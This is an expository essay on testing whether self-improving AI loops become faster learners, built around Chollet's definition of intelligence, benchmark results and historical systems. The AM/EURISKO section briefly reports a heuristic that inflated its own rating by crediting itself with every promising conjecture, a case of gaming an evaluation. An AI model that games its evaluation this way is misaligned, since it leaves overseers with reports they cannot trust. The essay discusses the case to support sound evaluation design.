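# Skill-acquisition efficiency as a test of genuine self-improvement in AI

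## Why a rising score does not show faster learning

In a self-improving loop, an AI system repeatedly changes itself or its successor and keeps the changes that pass some test. Suppose the system's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) rises from 60% to 80% over several rounds. The system is now more skilled at those tasks, but the score alone does not show whether it has also become better at learning.

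François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that skill is only the product. His ARC-AGI benchmarks, which began with that work, are collections of puzzles and, later, games whose rules a system must work out from a few examples or from play. For a self-improving loop, the argument leads to testing whether the system learns unfamiliar tasks faster after each round, which is a stricter test than whether its score rises.

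### The parts of a loop

Most current loops are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It uses these predictions to write answers, code or commands. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools.

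The improver is the part of the loop that proposes and selects changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) defines it as a mathematical function that takes a history of failures and returns a procedure. An improver can train the model further, or it can leave the model unchanged and rewrite the harness. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) uses this division to classify the field's benchmarks.

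Changes to the harness can shift a score substantially. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent told to improve itself in general, with no benchmark results to guide it, raised its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 65.2% to 73.2%. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change. In the same run, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 82.0% to 77.2%. In another run, where the goal was to improve at knowledge, SimpleQA accuracy rose to 88.0% and GPQA Diamond accuracy fell to 53.0%. This pattern fits a harness tuned toward one kind of question better than it fits a system that has become good at learning in general.

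### Three explanations of the same rise

The system's score could have risen from 60% to 80% for several reasons. The system may have stored answers, or tricks that work on those tasks and few others. It may have tried more candidate solutions before settling on one. Or it may have become a better learner that gets more out of each example. Real self-improvement loops can combine all of these, but only better learning gives a reason to expect faster progress on an unfamiliar task.

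People readily infer an ability to learn from skill because the two go together in humans. As Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who could learn chess could have learned many other things. A chess program's strength is not evidence of the same ability, because its programmers may have written the knowledge in or trained it on more games than a person could play in many lifetimes.

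A score can also rise by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer per problem each time. The model appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9, though nobody had trained it between the tests. Most such changes came from how the server batched requests. A net change of three problems in 200 is too small for chance to explain the loop's twenty-point gain in the example, but chance could explain smaller gains. The general-purpose run in *RSI-Env* also raised the score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 56.7%, which is one more correct answer on a thirty-problem test.

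The crudest way to raise a score is to memorise answers. *SEA-Eval* (2026) had AI agents repeat identical tasks several times, and one agent, OpenClaw, became extremely cheap to run on the repeats. Case analysis suggested that it had memorised the answers. On a graph of cost against practice, this would look just like fast learning.

Tricks are harder to spot because they also work on tasks similar to the practised ones. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a gain as self-improvement only to the extent that it persists on tasks the system never met while it was changing, and calls a gain confined to the practice tasks "task fitting". It tested three improvement methods on a set of games. After practice on a reasoning game called Sweepmine, the agents from all three methods did better on fresh instances of it and on harder ones. The strongest rose from 0.150 to 0.436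 at the practice difficulty and from 0.107 to 0.350 above it. On Hero, another game that mainly calls for reasoning, the same agents all scored slightly below their unpractised versions (the strongest fell from 0.097 to 0.077). They had learned something real about Sweepmine, but it did not help them with Hero. Practice on Hero did help with Sweepmine, so transfer between the two games exists but is hard to predict.

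The usual defence is to test the system on held-out tasks, which nobody used to train it or to choose among its versions. Tasks used only for choosing must also be excluded because, if an improver tries a hundred changes and keeps those that score highest, some will have scored well by luck, and their scores will overstate what they can do. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) addresses this by testing several versions of an agent on four outside benchmarks that played no part in selection. The gains held up on all four but did not grow steadily. Version 85 did best on two of the benchmarks, and the earlier version 47 did best on the other two.

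An agent can raise its score by searching longer, without learning anything. A coding agent that drafts fifty programs, tests them and submits the best will usually beat the same agent when it submits its only draft. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures this effect using tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and Elo, the rating scale used in chess. Two methods that repeatedly propose and evaluate solutions kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 4 million, but each doubling eventually produced no more gain than the one before. Both methods started ahead of Kimi Code, a general coding agent, which caught up after roughly 1 million tokens. At Kimi Code's last checkpoint, the three were within about 20 Elo points of one another, a gap at which the higher-rated agent is expected to win about 53% of matches.

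If an evaluator gives the later version of a loop a bigger budget than the earlier one, a higher score may reflect the extra budget rather than faster learning. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) guards against this by fixing two budgets for every method it compares, one for solving a task and one for making lasting changes between tasks.

Training can also raise a score by making a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. If a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts, training on its own successes may lead it to solve that problem nearly every time. A user could have got the same answer from the old model by asking twenty times. *Phantom Gains* tested for improvement beyond sharpening on 22 competition problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three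 forms of self-training each improved between none and two of the 22, while training on the output of a stronger outside model improved 8 to 11. The comparison was inconclusive on the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, so the result applies to rare successes and leaves open whether self-training can produce wholly new abilities.

Both self-training and the outside teacher also made the model fail some problems it had previously solved. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model was close to the border between solving and failing them, each method produced between 88 and 106 such failures. Measurement noise alone would account for about 8.

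To test whether the 80% version learns faster than the 60% version, researchers can give both a kind of task that neither has seen, with equal practice and equal computation, and measure how quickly each improves. If the higher score came from stored answers, the newer version should learn no faster than the old one. If it came from longer search, equal computation should remove the advantage. A better learner should need less practice to reach a given level, perhaps ten attempts where its predecessor needed thirty.

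An evaluator has to measure a system's starting score separately from its rate of improvement. If one version starts a new task at 40% because it has accumulated useful knowledge, another starts at 20%, and both gain two points per attempt, they are learning at the same rate. A single score on a held-out benchmark combines the starting point with the rate, so good results on held-out tasks do not show faster learning, though they are much better evidence of it than good results on practice tasks. The same problem arises when evaluating the improver, and the remedy is to give an old and a new improver the same starting system and the same budget.

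### AM and EURISKO

The difficulty is older than language models. In 1976 Douglas Lenat completed AM, a program that formed mathematical concepts by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. It began with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, as Lenat reported in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982). In its longest run, an hour of processor time, it defined about 200 new concepts, roughly half of them reasonable, and reached the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture. Then it got stuck in number theory and started producing concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) traces the early success to the way AM represented concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, which it altered to make new ones. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp definition often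 gives another meaningful mathematical definition. In that sense, much of what AM "discovered" was easy to reach from the start. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that the definitions later grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same alterations stopped producing much of use.

In EURISKO, AM's successor, Lenat tried to have heuristics improve other heuristics, which makes it an early self-improving loop. The new heuristics were almost always useless at first, but results improved after Lenat redesigned the representation so that heuristics, too, consisted of short pieces of code, about 3 lines each instead of 60. EURISKO then designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. It also produced a heuristic whose rating rose nearly to the maximum because it listed itself as a discoverer of every promising conjecture. By 1987 Lenat, with Edward Feigenbaum,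 had a further explanation for why both programs had stalled, which was that they had lacked "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine". Dietterich quoted that line in *Lenat's AM program* (1987) and complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of the explanations. The lack of testing limits what the case can prove. Still, in all of Lenat's explanations the early burst drew on something that people had supplied beforehand, and if any of them is right, a count of AM's first few hundred concepts was a poor guide to how it would do on the next few hundred.

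It is an open question whether faster learning of unfamiliar tasks is the right standard for present-day loops, since a loop that only accumulates skill may still do valuable work. It is also unclear which systems, if any, meet that standard.

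## Chollet's definition of intelligence and its formula

AI researchers have worked with two ideas of intelligence since the field began, each associated with one of its founders. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. By that standard, a machine that plays chess well has succeeded, at least at chess. John McCarthy cared more about generality, and a later paraphrase of McCarthy's view describes AI as making machines do tasks that are new to them and that nobody has prepared them for. Chollet takes McCarthy's side and, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, criticizes the field for continuing to measure itself by Minsky's standard, with matches against champions at chess, Go and video games.

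### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that that standard is flawed because developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, either by writing knowledge about the task into the system or by giving it more training data. Neither method necessarily makes the system better at learning anything else.

Suppose a program plays a video game using a lookup table of situations, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the nearest stored one and copies the move. This program has almost no ability to handle situations unlike its stored examples. But if the developer can generate as many games as they want, they can fill the table so densely that a close match always exists, and the program will play well.

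Chollet's real-life example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found within days reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were generally not far from the lookup table, though he allowed that later ones might do better.

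Chess was an earlier example of the same problem. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and computing pioneer, listed search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning as abilities people need to play chess. Researchers assumed that a machine would need these general abilities too, so building a champion would reveal how the mind works. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by other means, and little of what its builders learned applied beyond similar board games.

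So a chess title is evidence that a person has a general ability to learn, because the person had to learn the game. Deep Blue's chess is not evidence of such an ability, because its engineers supplied it. Chollet credits the intelligence to the engineers, who could also have written a program for an unrelated problem, which Deep Blue could not have done.

This also lets Chollet answer an old complaint among AI researchers, that critics move the goalposts by no longer calling a feat intelligent once a machine can do it. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, even if they put it badly, because no single task can prove intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new ones. He grants that someone who only wants a chess program can still judge it by how well it plays.

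### Task, system and skill program

To express his argument mathematically, Chollet separates the thing that learns from the thing that performs. An "intelligent system" produces skill programs, each of which takes in a situation and returns a response. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. Even if the network is highly skilled, any intelligence belongs to the process that made it.

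In Chollet's scheme, a task is anything that generates situations, scores responses and sends back feedback. A situation might be a chess position or a frame of a video game. The feedback may be complete, partial or late. The task also has a state that carries over between moves, so one move can affect what happens next.

Training is a cycle:

1. The task generates a situation.
2. The system, which has not yet seen that situation, produces a skill program.
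3. The skill program responds.
4. The task scores the response and sends feedback.
5. The system updates itself, the task updates its state, and the cycle starts again.

Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. When it ends, the system produces a final skill program, and the evaluation phase runs that program on a new series of situations. The program may keep a working memory, but the system that made it is no longer involved. Skill is the program's average result over all possible evaluations. Each task has a skill threshold, θ (theta), above which a program counts as having solved it.

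Freezing the program this way lets Chollet measure its skill at a single moment. A child keeps learning during an exam, and Chollet would model the exam as more training with the feedback left blank. The definitions also assume that the system starts every task afresh, with only its built-in knowledge. Chollet chose this for simplicity and notes that the definitions could be extended to systems that carry what they learn from one task to the next. Measuring a system that improves itself over many rounds requires that extension.

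### Measuring knowledge in bits

The formula compares what a system knew beforehand, what it learned from practice and how far it had to go beyond its practice, so it needs one unit for all three. Chollet takes the unit from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a string by H, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have a very low H because a tiny program can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have an H of about a million because no program can do much better than list them. A solution to a task is a program, and programs are strings too, so a solution also has an H.

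The conditional version, H(s | t), is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t as input. It is close to zero if t contains s, and about as large as H(s) if t is unrelated to s. Subtracting H(s | t) from H(s) therefore gives the amount of information that t contains about s.

Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold on a task. Chollet expresses prior knowledge, experience and generalization difficulty as fractions of H(S).

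Prior knowledge, P, is the share of the solution that the system holds before training starts:

P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S)

Only information relevant to the task counts. An encyclopedia stored in a system barely lowers its score on a task where the encyclopedia is no help.

Experience, E, is the new and relevant information that arrives during training. At each step, one asks how much the latest data could shorten the remaining description of the solution, if the system made perfect use of it:

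experience at one step = H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data)

E is the sum of these amounts over all the steps, divided by H(S). Because each amount is conditional on "system now", repeating material that a fast learner has already absorbed doesn't add to its E. If one system absorbs everything useful in ten steps and another needs the same material for a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps of experience for the first and a hundred for the second.

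Generalization difficulty, GD, is about how far a good solution must go beyond what sufficed in training. Let T be the shortest program that would have done as well as possible on the training situations. Then:

GD = H(S | T, initial system) / H(S)

GD is 0 when T and the system's built-in knowledge already contain the solution, and close to 1 when they are almost no help. Chollet also defines a simpler version that leaves out the initial system. In words, the paper describes GD as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training solution "explains", but the formula measures the fraction that remains unexplained. The surrounding discussion makes sense only if the formula is right. The verbal definition of P contains a similar slip in the other direction.

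Chollet gives a small example in which a shortest program that fits the training data fails on a new case, contrary to what many people would expect. The training data is two points on a line: −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is to answer "true" whenever the number is above zero. This rule gets a new point wrong: −0.1, labeled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The short rule had discarded the points' exact positions, which weren't needed to fit the training data but mattered for the new point. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra information, which a program that is as short as possible leaves out.

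### The formula

For a single task and a single curriculum, the core of the formula is GD / (P + E). Chollet multiplies this by the skill threshold θ and by a weight ω (omega), which stands for how much we value a solution to the task. The rest is averaging:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × sum over curricula of (probability of the curriculum × GD / (P + E))]

The average covers a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. The sum covers only those curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that reaches it half the time gets roughly half the credit. A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the best skill the system can ever reach. Chollet summarizes the formula as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided that the skills are valuable and that learning them involves real uncertainty.

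To see how the ratio works, suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 100 bits long and two systems both reach it. System A starts with 80 of the bits, gains 10 from practice and generalizes the last 10, meaning it gets them right although its practice did not require them. System B starts with 20, gains 30 and generalizes 50.

| | Prior knowledge | Practice | Generalization | GD / (P + E) |
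|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10/90, about 0.11 |
| System B | 20 bits | 30 bits | 50 bits | 50/50, or 1 |

The two systems tie on a test of skill, but B scores nine times as high as A on Chollet's measure. A system that started with all 100 bits would score zero however well it performed, because it would have nothing left to learn.

The example simplifies the paper's definitions by assigning every bit to exactly one source. In the paper, the quantities can overlap. Practice data may contain information that the shortest training solution leaves out, like the positions of the two points on the line, and this information counts towards both E and GD. If all the bits that A and B generalized had been in their practice data but left out of that solution, E would be 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the scores would be 0.1 and 0.5. B would still be well ahead, but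 by a factor of five. The order of the two systems is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact values in the table mean little.

### What the formula cannot measure and what it leaves out

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. Someone who finds a 120-bit solution knows that H is at most 120, but no general method can rule out a shorter one. The logician Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H.

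Gurevich also objects to the use of ratios. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because changing the language alters H by no more than some constant. In a fraction, though, a large constant can outweigh the original lengths. Suppose the numerator and denominator of GD are 1 bit and 100 bits, so GD is 0.01. If both lengths are a million bits longer in another language, GD becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost 1, and the same task goes from almost no generalization difficulty to almost the maximum.

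A language that adds a million bits to everything is an odd choice, and researchers could agree on one with very little knowledge built in, as Gurevich accepts. That would settle the ambiguity but would not make H computable. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can serve as inspiration and that Chollet's approach does not really depend on it. This seems right, since Chollet proves no theorems with the formula and describes any practical use of it as a matter of computable approximations. The much simpler advice for comparing two real systems is to choose tasks that both can learn, fix the level of skill, make sure that their prior knowledge is similar, and see which one needs less experience.

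The formula does not account for computation. Two systems with the same prior knowledge and the same practice get the same score for the same result, even if one tried ten candidate solutions and the other tried ten billion. A short section of the paper lists other kinds of efficiency that could be added as terms, including the computation needed to run a skill program, the computation needed to produce it, time, energy, and the risks a learner takes while gathering experience. Chollet set these aside because efficiency with information seemed the most useful target for research in 2019, and he expected the rest to matter in specialised applications. Computation has since become a much more central question, because developers of reasoning models can raise a score by letting the models work for longer.

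The later benchmarks only partly fill this gap. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the newest generation of the benchmark, lists computation among the resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, together with data, time and risk. But it measures them all by the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. This is a reasonable stand-in for data and risk, since each move yields an observation and may go wrong, but it doesn't measure how much a program computes between moves.

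Prior knowledge is a different problem, because Chollet wants to control for only some of it. People are born with reflexes, some knowledge of the world (for instance, that objects persist or that small numbers add up), and what the paper calls meta-learning priors, which govern how a learner turns experience into knowledge. One such prior is the assumption that the world consists of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. A fair test should control for knowledge of the world but not for meta-learning priors, because Chollet thinks these are what the test should measure.

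Chollet admits in a footnote that the boundary between knowledge and learning ability is partly subjective. The brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could be classed as knowledge about space or as a specialised way of learning about it. The formula does not separate the two either, since P includes anything in the initial system that shortens the description of the solution, whether it is a fact or a learning strategy. Whether a system that changes itself has become more intelligent can therefore depend on whether the change is classed as a better way of learning or as stored knowledge, which would only give the system a more advanced starting point.

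### Universal intelligence and other rivals

The best-known formal alternative is older. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) gives their formula in a compact form:

I(π) = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V is its performance in the environment μ (its total reward, for example), and K is the environment's complexity, which Chollet calls H. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one.

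This measures performance, but the score also depends on learning. The agent does not know at first which environment it is in, and reward accumulates over its whole life, so slow learners score lower. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explains what this means for language models. The theory's ideal agent, AIXI, achieves the highest possible score by definition, although no computer could run it. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, a fair comparison would match it with a model's architecture and training method. Comparing it with a finished model would first require giving AIXI the same training data.

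The two definitions treat built-in knowledge differently. Chollet subtracts credit for it, while Legg and Hutter count whatever reward it brings. Legg and Hutter rely on breadth to guard against skill that comes from a developer's preparation, since no developer could prepare a system for every computable environment. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a simple lookup table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. The table only has to store what AIXI would do for a long enough initial stretch, because rewards after that point count for almost nothing. Nobody could build the table in practice, since no computer can work out AIXI's moves. Even so, Legg and Hutter's definition allows pure memory to earn a score close to the maximum, which Chollet's was designed to rule out.

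The choice of programming language undermines this measure as much as it undermines Chollet's ratio. Leike and Hutter proved that changing the reference machine that defines complexity can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or bring the score of any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. They consider the machines in these proofs unnatural, but no one has satisfactorily defined a natural one.

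The weights have critics as well. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence through decisions in many environments. But it rejects Legg and Hutter's justification for the weights, which appeals to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

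Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks should count. They want a single absolute scale for every possible agent, which Chollet thinks makes no sense. One argument is an analogy with physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and basketball correlate, so it is reasonable to call some people fit in general, yet even the fittest person would die at once on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when experimenters ask for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They cope well with shapes in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

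Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and he deliberately chooses human tasks because they are the only scope we can currently assess. A system that learned brilliantly, but only in a domain that doesn't interest people, would therefore score zero, because the weight ω for those tasks would be zero. Chollet accepts this and adds that we would probably not recognise such a system as intelligent anyway.

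The gap between the two camps has since narrowed a little. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the set to tasks of current and future human interest. The theory would lose many of its guarantees under a strict limit, so they also mention a softer version that only makes human-relevant tasks more probable. They use the score to describe where testing on wider and wider sets of tasks leads, rather than using it literally.

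Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that Chollet's definition descends from Legg and Hutter's and inherits its faults: both equate simplicity with generality, and both try to score software on its own, even though what it does depends on the hardware or body that runs it. The results of Gurevich and of Leike and Hutter support the concern about dependence on a machine. The criticism about simplicity fits Legg and Hutter much better than Chollet, whose example of the points on a line shows the simplest rule failing.

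Bennett prefers to start from the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. In Bennett's version, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. Efficient use of energy, which Chollet left out, counts as well as efficient use of data. However, the rule cannot rank two systems when each can do something the other cannot, which is usually the case with AI systems and people.

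### Is this really intelligence?

Gurevich agrees that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Creativity is an obvious example of what the definition might miss. Chollet had already conceded most of this by saying that many definitions can be valid and that his only aims to be useful to researchers.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich asked for an opinion, raises a harder question: what phenomenon in the world does Chollet's model correspond to? Calling the definition useful does not answer this, since a definition is useful only if it picks out something real. Chollet's own list of requirements for a good benchmark offers a better reply. The first is that its designers should establish by experiment how well success on the benchmark predicts success at a range of real-world tasks.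 If skill-acquisition efficiency is a real property, systems that acquire skills more efficiently on one set of unfamiliar tasks should also do so on others.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds Chollet's definition at odds with ordinary usage. Many studies report that children learn better than adults, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet could reply that the everyday word covers both fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. Psychologists since Raymond Cattell have distinguished the two. Chollet's definition is about fluid intelligence, and an adult who knows far more than a child may well have less of it.

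Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. If one student races to 90% and then slows down, while another starts slowly and pulls ahead near the end, it is unclear which learns more efficiently. Chollet partly addresses this by requiring a fixed skill threshold. The first student is more efficient up to 90%, but the second may be more efficient up to 99%. No single ranking holds at every level, so a claim that one system learns faster than another is incomplete without a specified level. A third complaint, that the definition presupposes unlimited data and computation, is a misreading, because a system's score falls as it uses more experience.

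*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares definitions of artificial general intelligence by what they count as an achievement. Some count performance on a set of tasks, and others count the share of paid work that a system could take over. One group of researchers asks whether a system matches a well-educated adult on a battery of psychological tests, and Google DeepMind places systems on a scale of levels. A system can therefore meet one definition but not another. The objection to Chollet's family of definitions is that it relies on one class of abstract puzzle, the ARC-AGI tasks, and so may measure a knack for those puzzles. Its defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must have a real gap in its abilities.

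Aguilera Briones calls this answer reasonable, and it is for systems that fail, but it doesn't address systems that pass. A system that passes may be an efficient learner in general, or its developers may have found a way to make it good at this kind of puzzle. The second case would be another example of skill that comes from built-in knowledge or training data rather than efficient learning. Strictly speaking, the objection is to the benchmark, since the scope in the formula can be any set of tasks. But because nobody can compute the formula, what gets measured as intelligence depends mostly on the tasks researchers choose, and the measure is narrow if those tasks are narrow.

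## How the definition becomes a test of a self-improving loop

Chollet's formula rates a single system that starts each task afresh, but a self-improving loop carries something over from one round to the next. The simplest way to extend the formula is to treat the system after each round as a new system and measure whether the experience it needs to learn an unfamiliar task falls from round to round.

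### Measuring learning speed after each round

Suppose a coding agent improves itself by repairing bugs in Python programs. An evaluator who wants to know whether it is becoming a faster learner could proceed as follows:

1. Save a copy of the system after every round.
2. Choose several families of tasks that the loop has never used, such as bugs in little-known programming languages, and fix a level of skill, say 80% of new bugs repaired.
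3. Give every saved copy the same families, the same feedback and the same amount of computation.
4. Count the trials (attempts followed by feedback) that each copy needs to reach the level, checking its skill on bugs it has not practised on.
5. Delete the copies, so that the test does not become part of the training.

The tasks should come from new families because a fresh Python bug is too close to what the agent practised. Chollet defines the generalization difficulty from one task to another as the share of the second task's solution that someone who already had the first task's solution would still need to supply. He extends the idea to whole sets of practice and test tasks. In practice, evaluators have to judge this difficulty from what the tasks require. A programming language with its own syntax and typical mistakes is a better test than another Python library.

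Every copy should also be able to reach the chosen level, because an early version that never gets to 80% has no trial count. Averaging only the successful runs would make an unreliable learner look fast. Reporting the share of runs that reached the level alongside the average number of trials avoids this.

Holding computation constant matters because a system can do a lot of computation within one trial. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated robot tasks. The standard limits allowed between 8 and 76 seconds of robot motion, but the model computed for 55 minutes on average. An evaluator who counted only the robot's movements would have left out nearly all of that work. The limit should cover both the computation that goes into each response and the computation that updates the system between trials. A single limit may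 handicap a version that learns best when it thinks for longer, so repeating the test at two or three limits is safer.

### Four gains that look alike

The Python agent could improve in four ways, and a rising score can reflect any of them.

It may simply repair more Python bugs. An evaluator can check this by giving the first and last versions fresh Python bugs.

It may also have stored knowledge that is useful elsewhere. If its notes on debugging apply to the new language, it will start there with a higher score than its predecessor did. Researchers who study transfer between tasks call this a jumpstart (*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, 2020).

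Alternatively, it may learn the new language faster, gaining more from each trial. This is the gain that Chollet's definition is about.

Finally, the improver may have got better, so that its changes to a system help more than its predecessor's would have.

A version that starts closer to a fixed level needs fewer trials to reach it even if it learns no faster, so counting those trials alone does not separate faster learning from a jumpstart. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can choose families on which every version starts near zero, or count only the trials between two levels that all versions pass through, such as 40% and 80%.

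Averages over training have the same weakness. Some researchers use the term "forward transfer" for a system's performance on a new task before training on it. In LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks learned in sequence, the term means success averaged over all of training. A robot that improves steadily from zero to 80% would get the same average as one that stays at 40% and learns nothing.

### Two loops and the cost of getting faster

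Two hypothetical loops both start at 60% on their own benchmarks. Each system initially needs 100 trials to go from near zero to the chosen level on an unfamiliar task.

| | Benchmark before | Benchmark after | Trials on a new task before | Trials on a new task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop A | 60% | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| Loop B | 60% | 70% | 100 | 40 |

Loop A gained three times as much on its benchmark, but only loop B became faster at learning new tasks. If computation was equal and the new tasks were unfamiliar, only B passes the test.

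But suppose loop B used 1,000,000 trials to improve itself. It now saves 60 trials on each new task, so it must do about 16,700 tasks to save as many trials as it used. Someone with fewer tasks would have used fewer trials overall without improving the system.

The break-even point depends on the resources a trial uses. If the loop practised in a simulator where a trial uses a thousandth of the resources of a real one, it breaks even on the 17th task. Software can also be copied, so a thousand copies could share the 16,700 tasks and do about 17 each. The total can hide large differences between rounds. If the first 100,000 trials brought the requirement down from 100 to 50, they break even after 2,000 tasks. The other 900,000, which brought it from 50 to 40, take 90,000 tasks to break even. Measuring after every round is worthwhile because it shows when the loop should have stopped.

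The underlying problem is whether to count what the system gained in earlier rounds as prior knowledge, as experience, or as part of the learner. To see how this choice affects Chollet's ratio, suppose a task's shortest solution is 100 bits long and each bit is assigned to one source, as before. Before improving itself, the system holds 20 bits, gets 50 from practice and generalizes 30, so it scores 30/(20 + 50), or 0.43. It then gains 30 bits of lasting help from the loop and needs only 20 bits from practice instead of 50.

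| How the evaluator counts the 30 bits | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As prior knowledge | 50 | 20 | 0.43 |
| As experience, charged to this task alone | 20 | 50 | 0.43 |
| As experience, shared among ten similar tasks | 20 | 23 | 0.70 |
| As part of the learner | 20 | 20 | 0.75 |

Every row describes the same system, but depending on the accounting, it has either not improved at all or improved by three quarters. The formula as written gives the first row, because it counts anything useful in the initial system as prior knowledge. Chollet thinks a test should measure learning strategies, so his view supports the last row if the 30 bits are a learning strategy.

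This problem also arose in earlier research on transfer. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* distinguishes "weak transfer", which leaves the time spent on earlier tasks out of the learning curve, from "strong transfer", which includes it. Loop B is faster from its first new task under weak transfer, but its curve starts a million trials late under strong transfer.

We don't count the evolution of the human brain as part of a child's experience, but Chollet gives a reason to treat a loop's earlier rounds differently. Evolution passes information into genes very slowly, and only about conditions that stay the same for a long time, so people cannot be born knowing much about any particular modern task. A loop, by contrast, can write gigabytes of task-specific notes in an afternoon. I therefore think it is reasonable to leave a loop's earlier rounds out of the count only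 where their benefit shows up across many unrelated task families, because stored knowledge of each family is then an unlikely explanation.

Whichever way evaluators count, they can report both a loop's new learning speed and the number of trials it used. Trial counts from current studies are hard to compare. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of FIERCE, a robot-learning system whose developers report 300 practice attempts per condition on each task. That figure leaves out the initial set-up, the resets between attempts and the times when people stepped in.

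### Schmidhuber's criterion of accelerating reward

The idea of judging a self-modifying system by whether it speeds up is older than Chollet's definition. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues worked on programs that could change how they learned. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, a chapter from that period, uses "learning to learn" for cases where experience improves the initial learning algorithm itself. The researchers used the success-story algorithm to decide which changes to keep. As Schmidhuber explains in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, the agent undoes any earlier self-modification if its reward per unit of time has not increased since.

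Suppose an agent earns 100 points in its first 100 minutes and changes itself. It earns 150 in the next 100 minutes, changes itself again, and earns 120 in the 100 minutes after that. It has averaged 1.23 points a minute over its life, 1.35 since the first change and 1.20 since the second. The agent keeps the first change because 1.35 is higher than its lifetime average of 1.23, and undoes the second because 1.20 is lower than 1.35.

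This rule handles the accounting problem by counting against each change all the time that follows it, including time the agent spends practising or making further changes. A change that leads to a long period of unrewarded practice is kept only if later rewards make up for that time.

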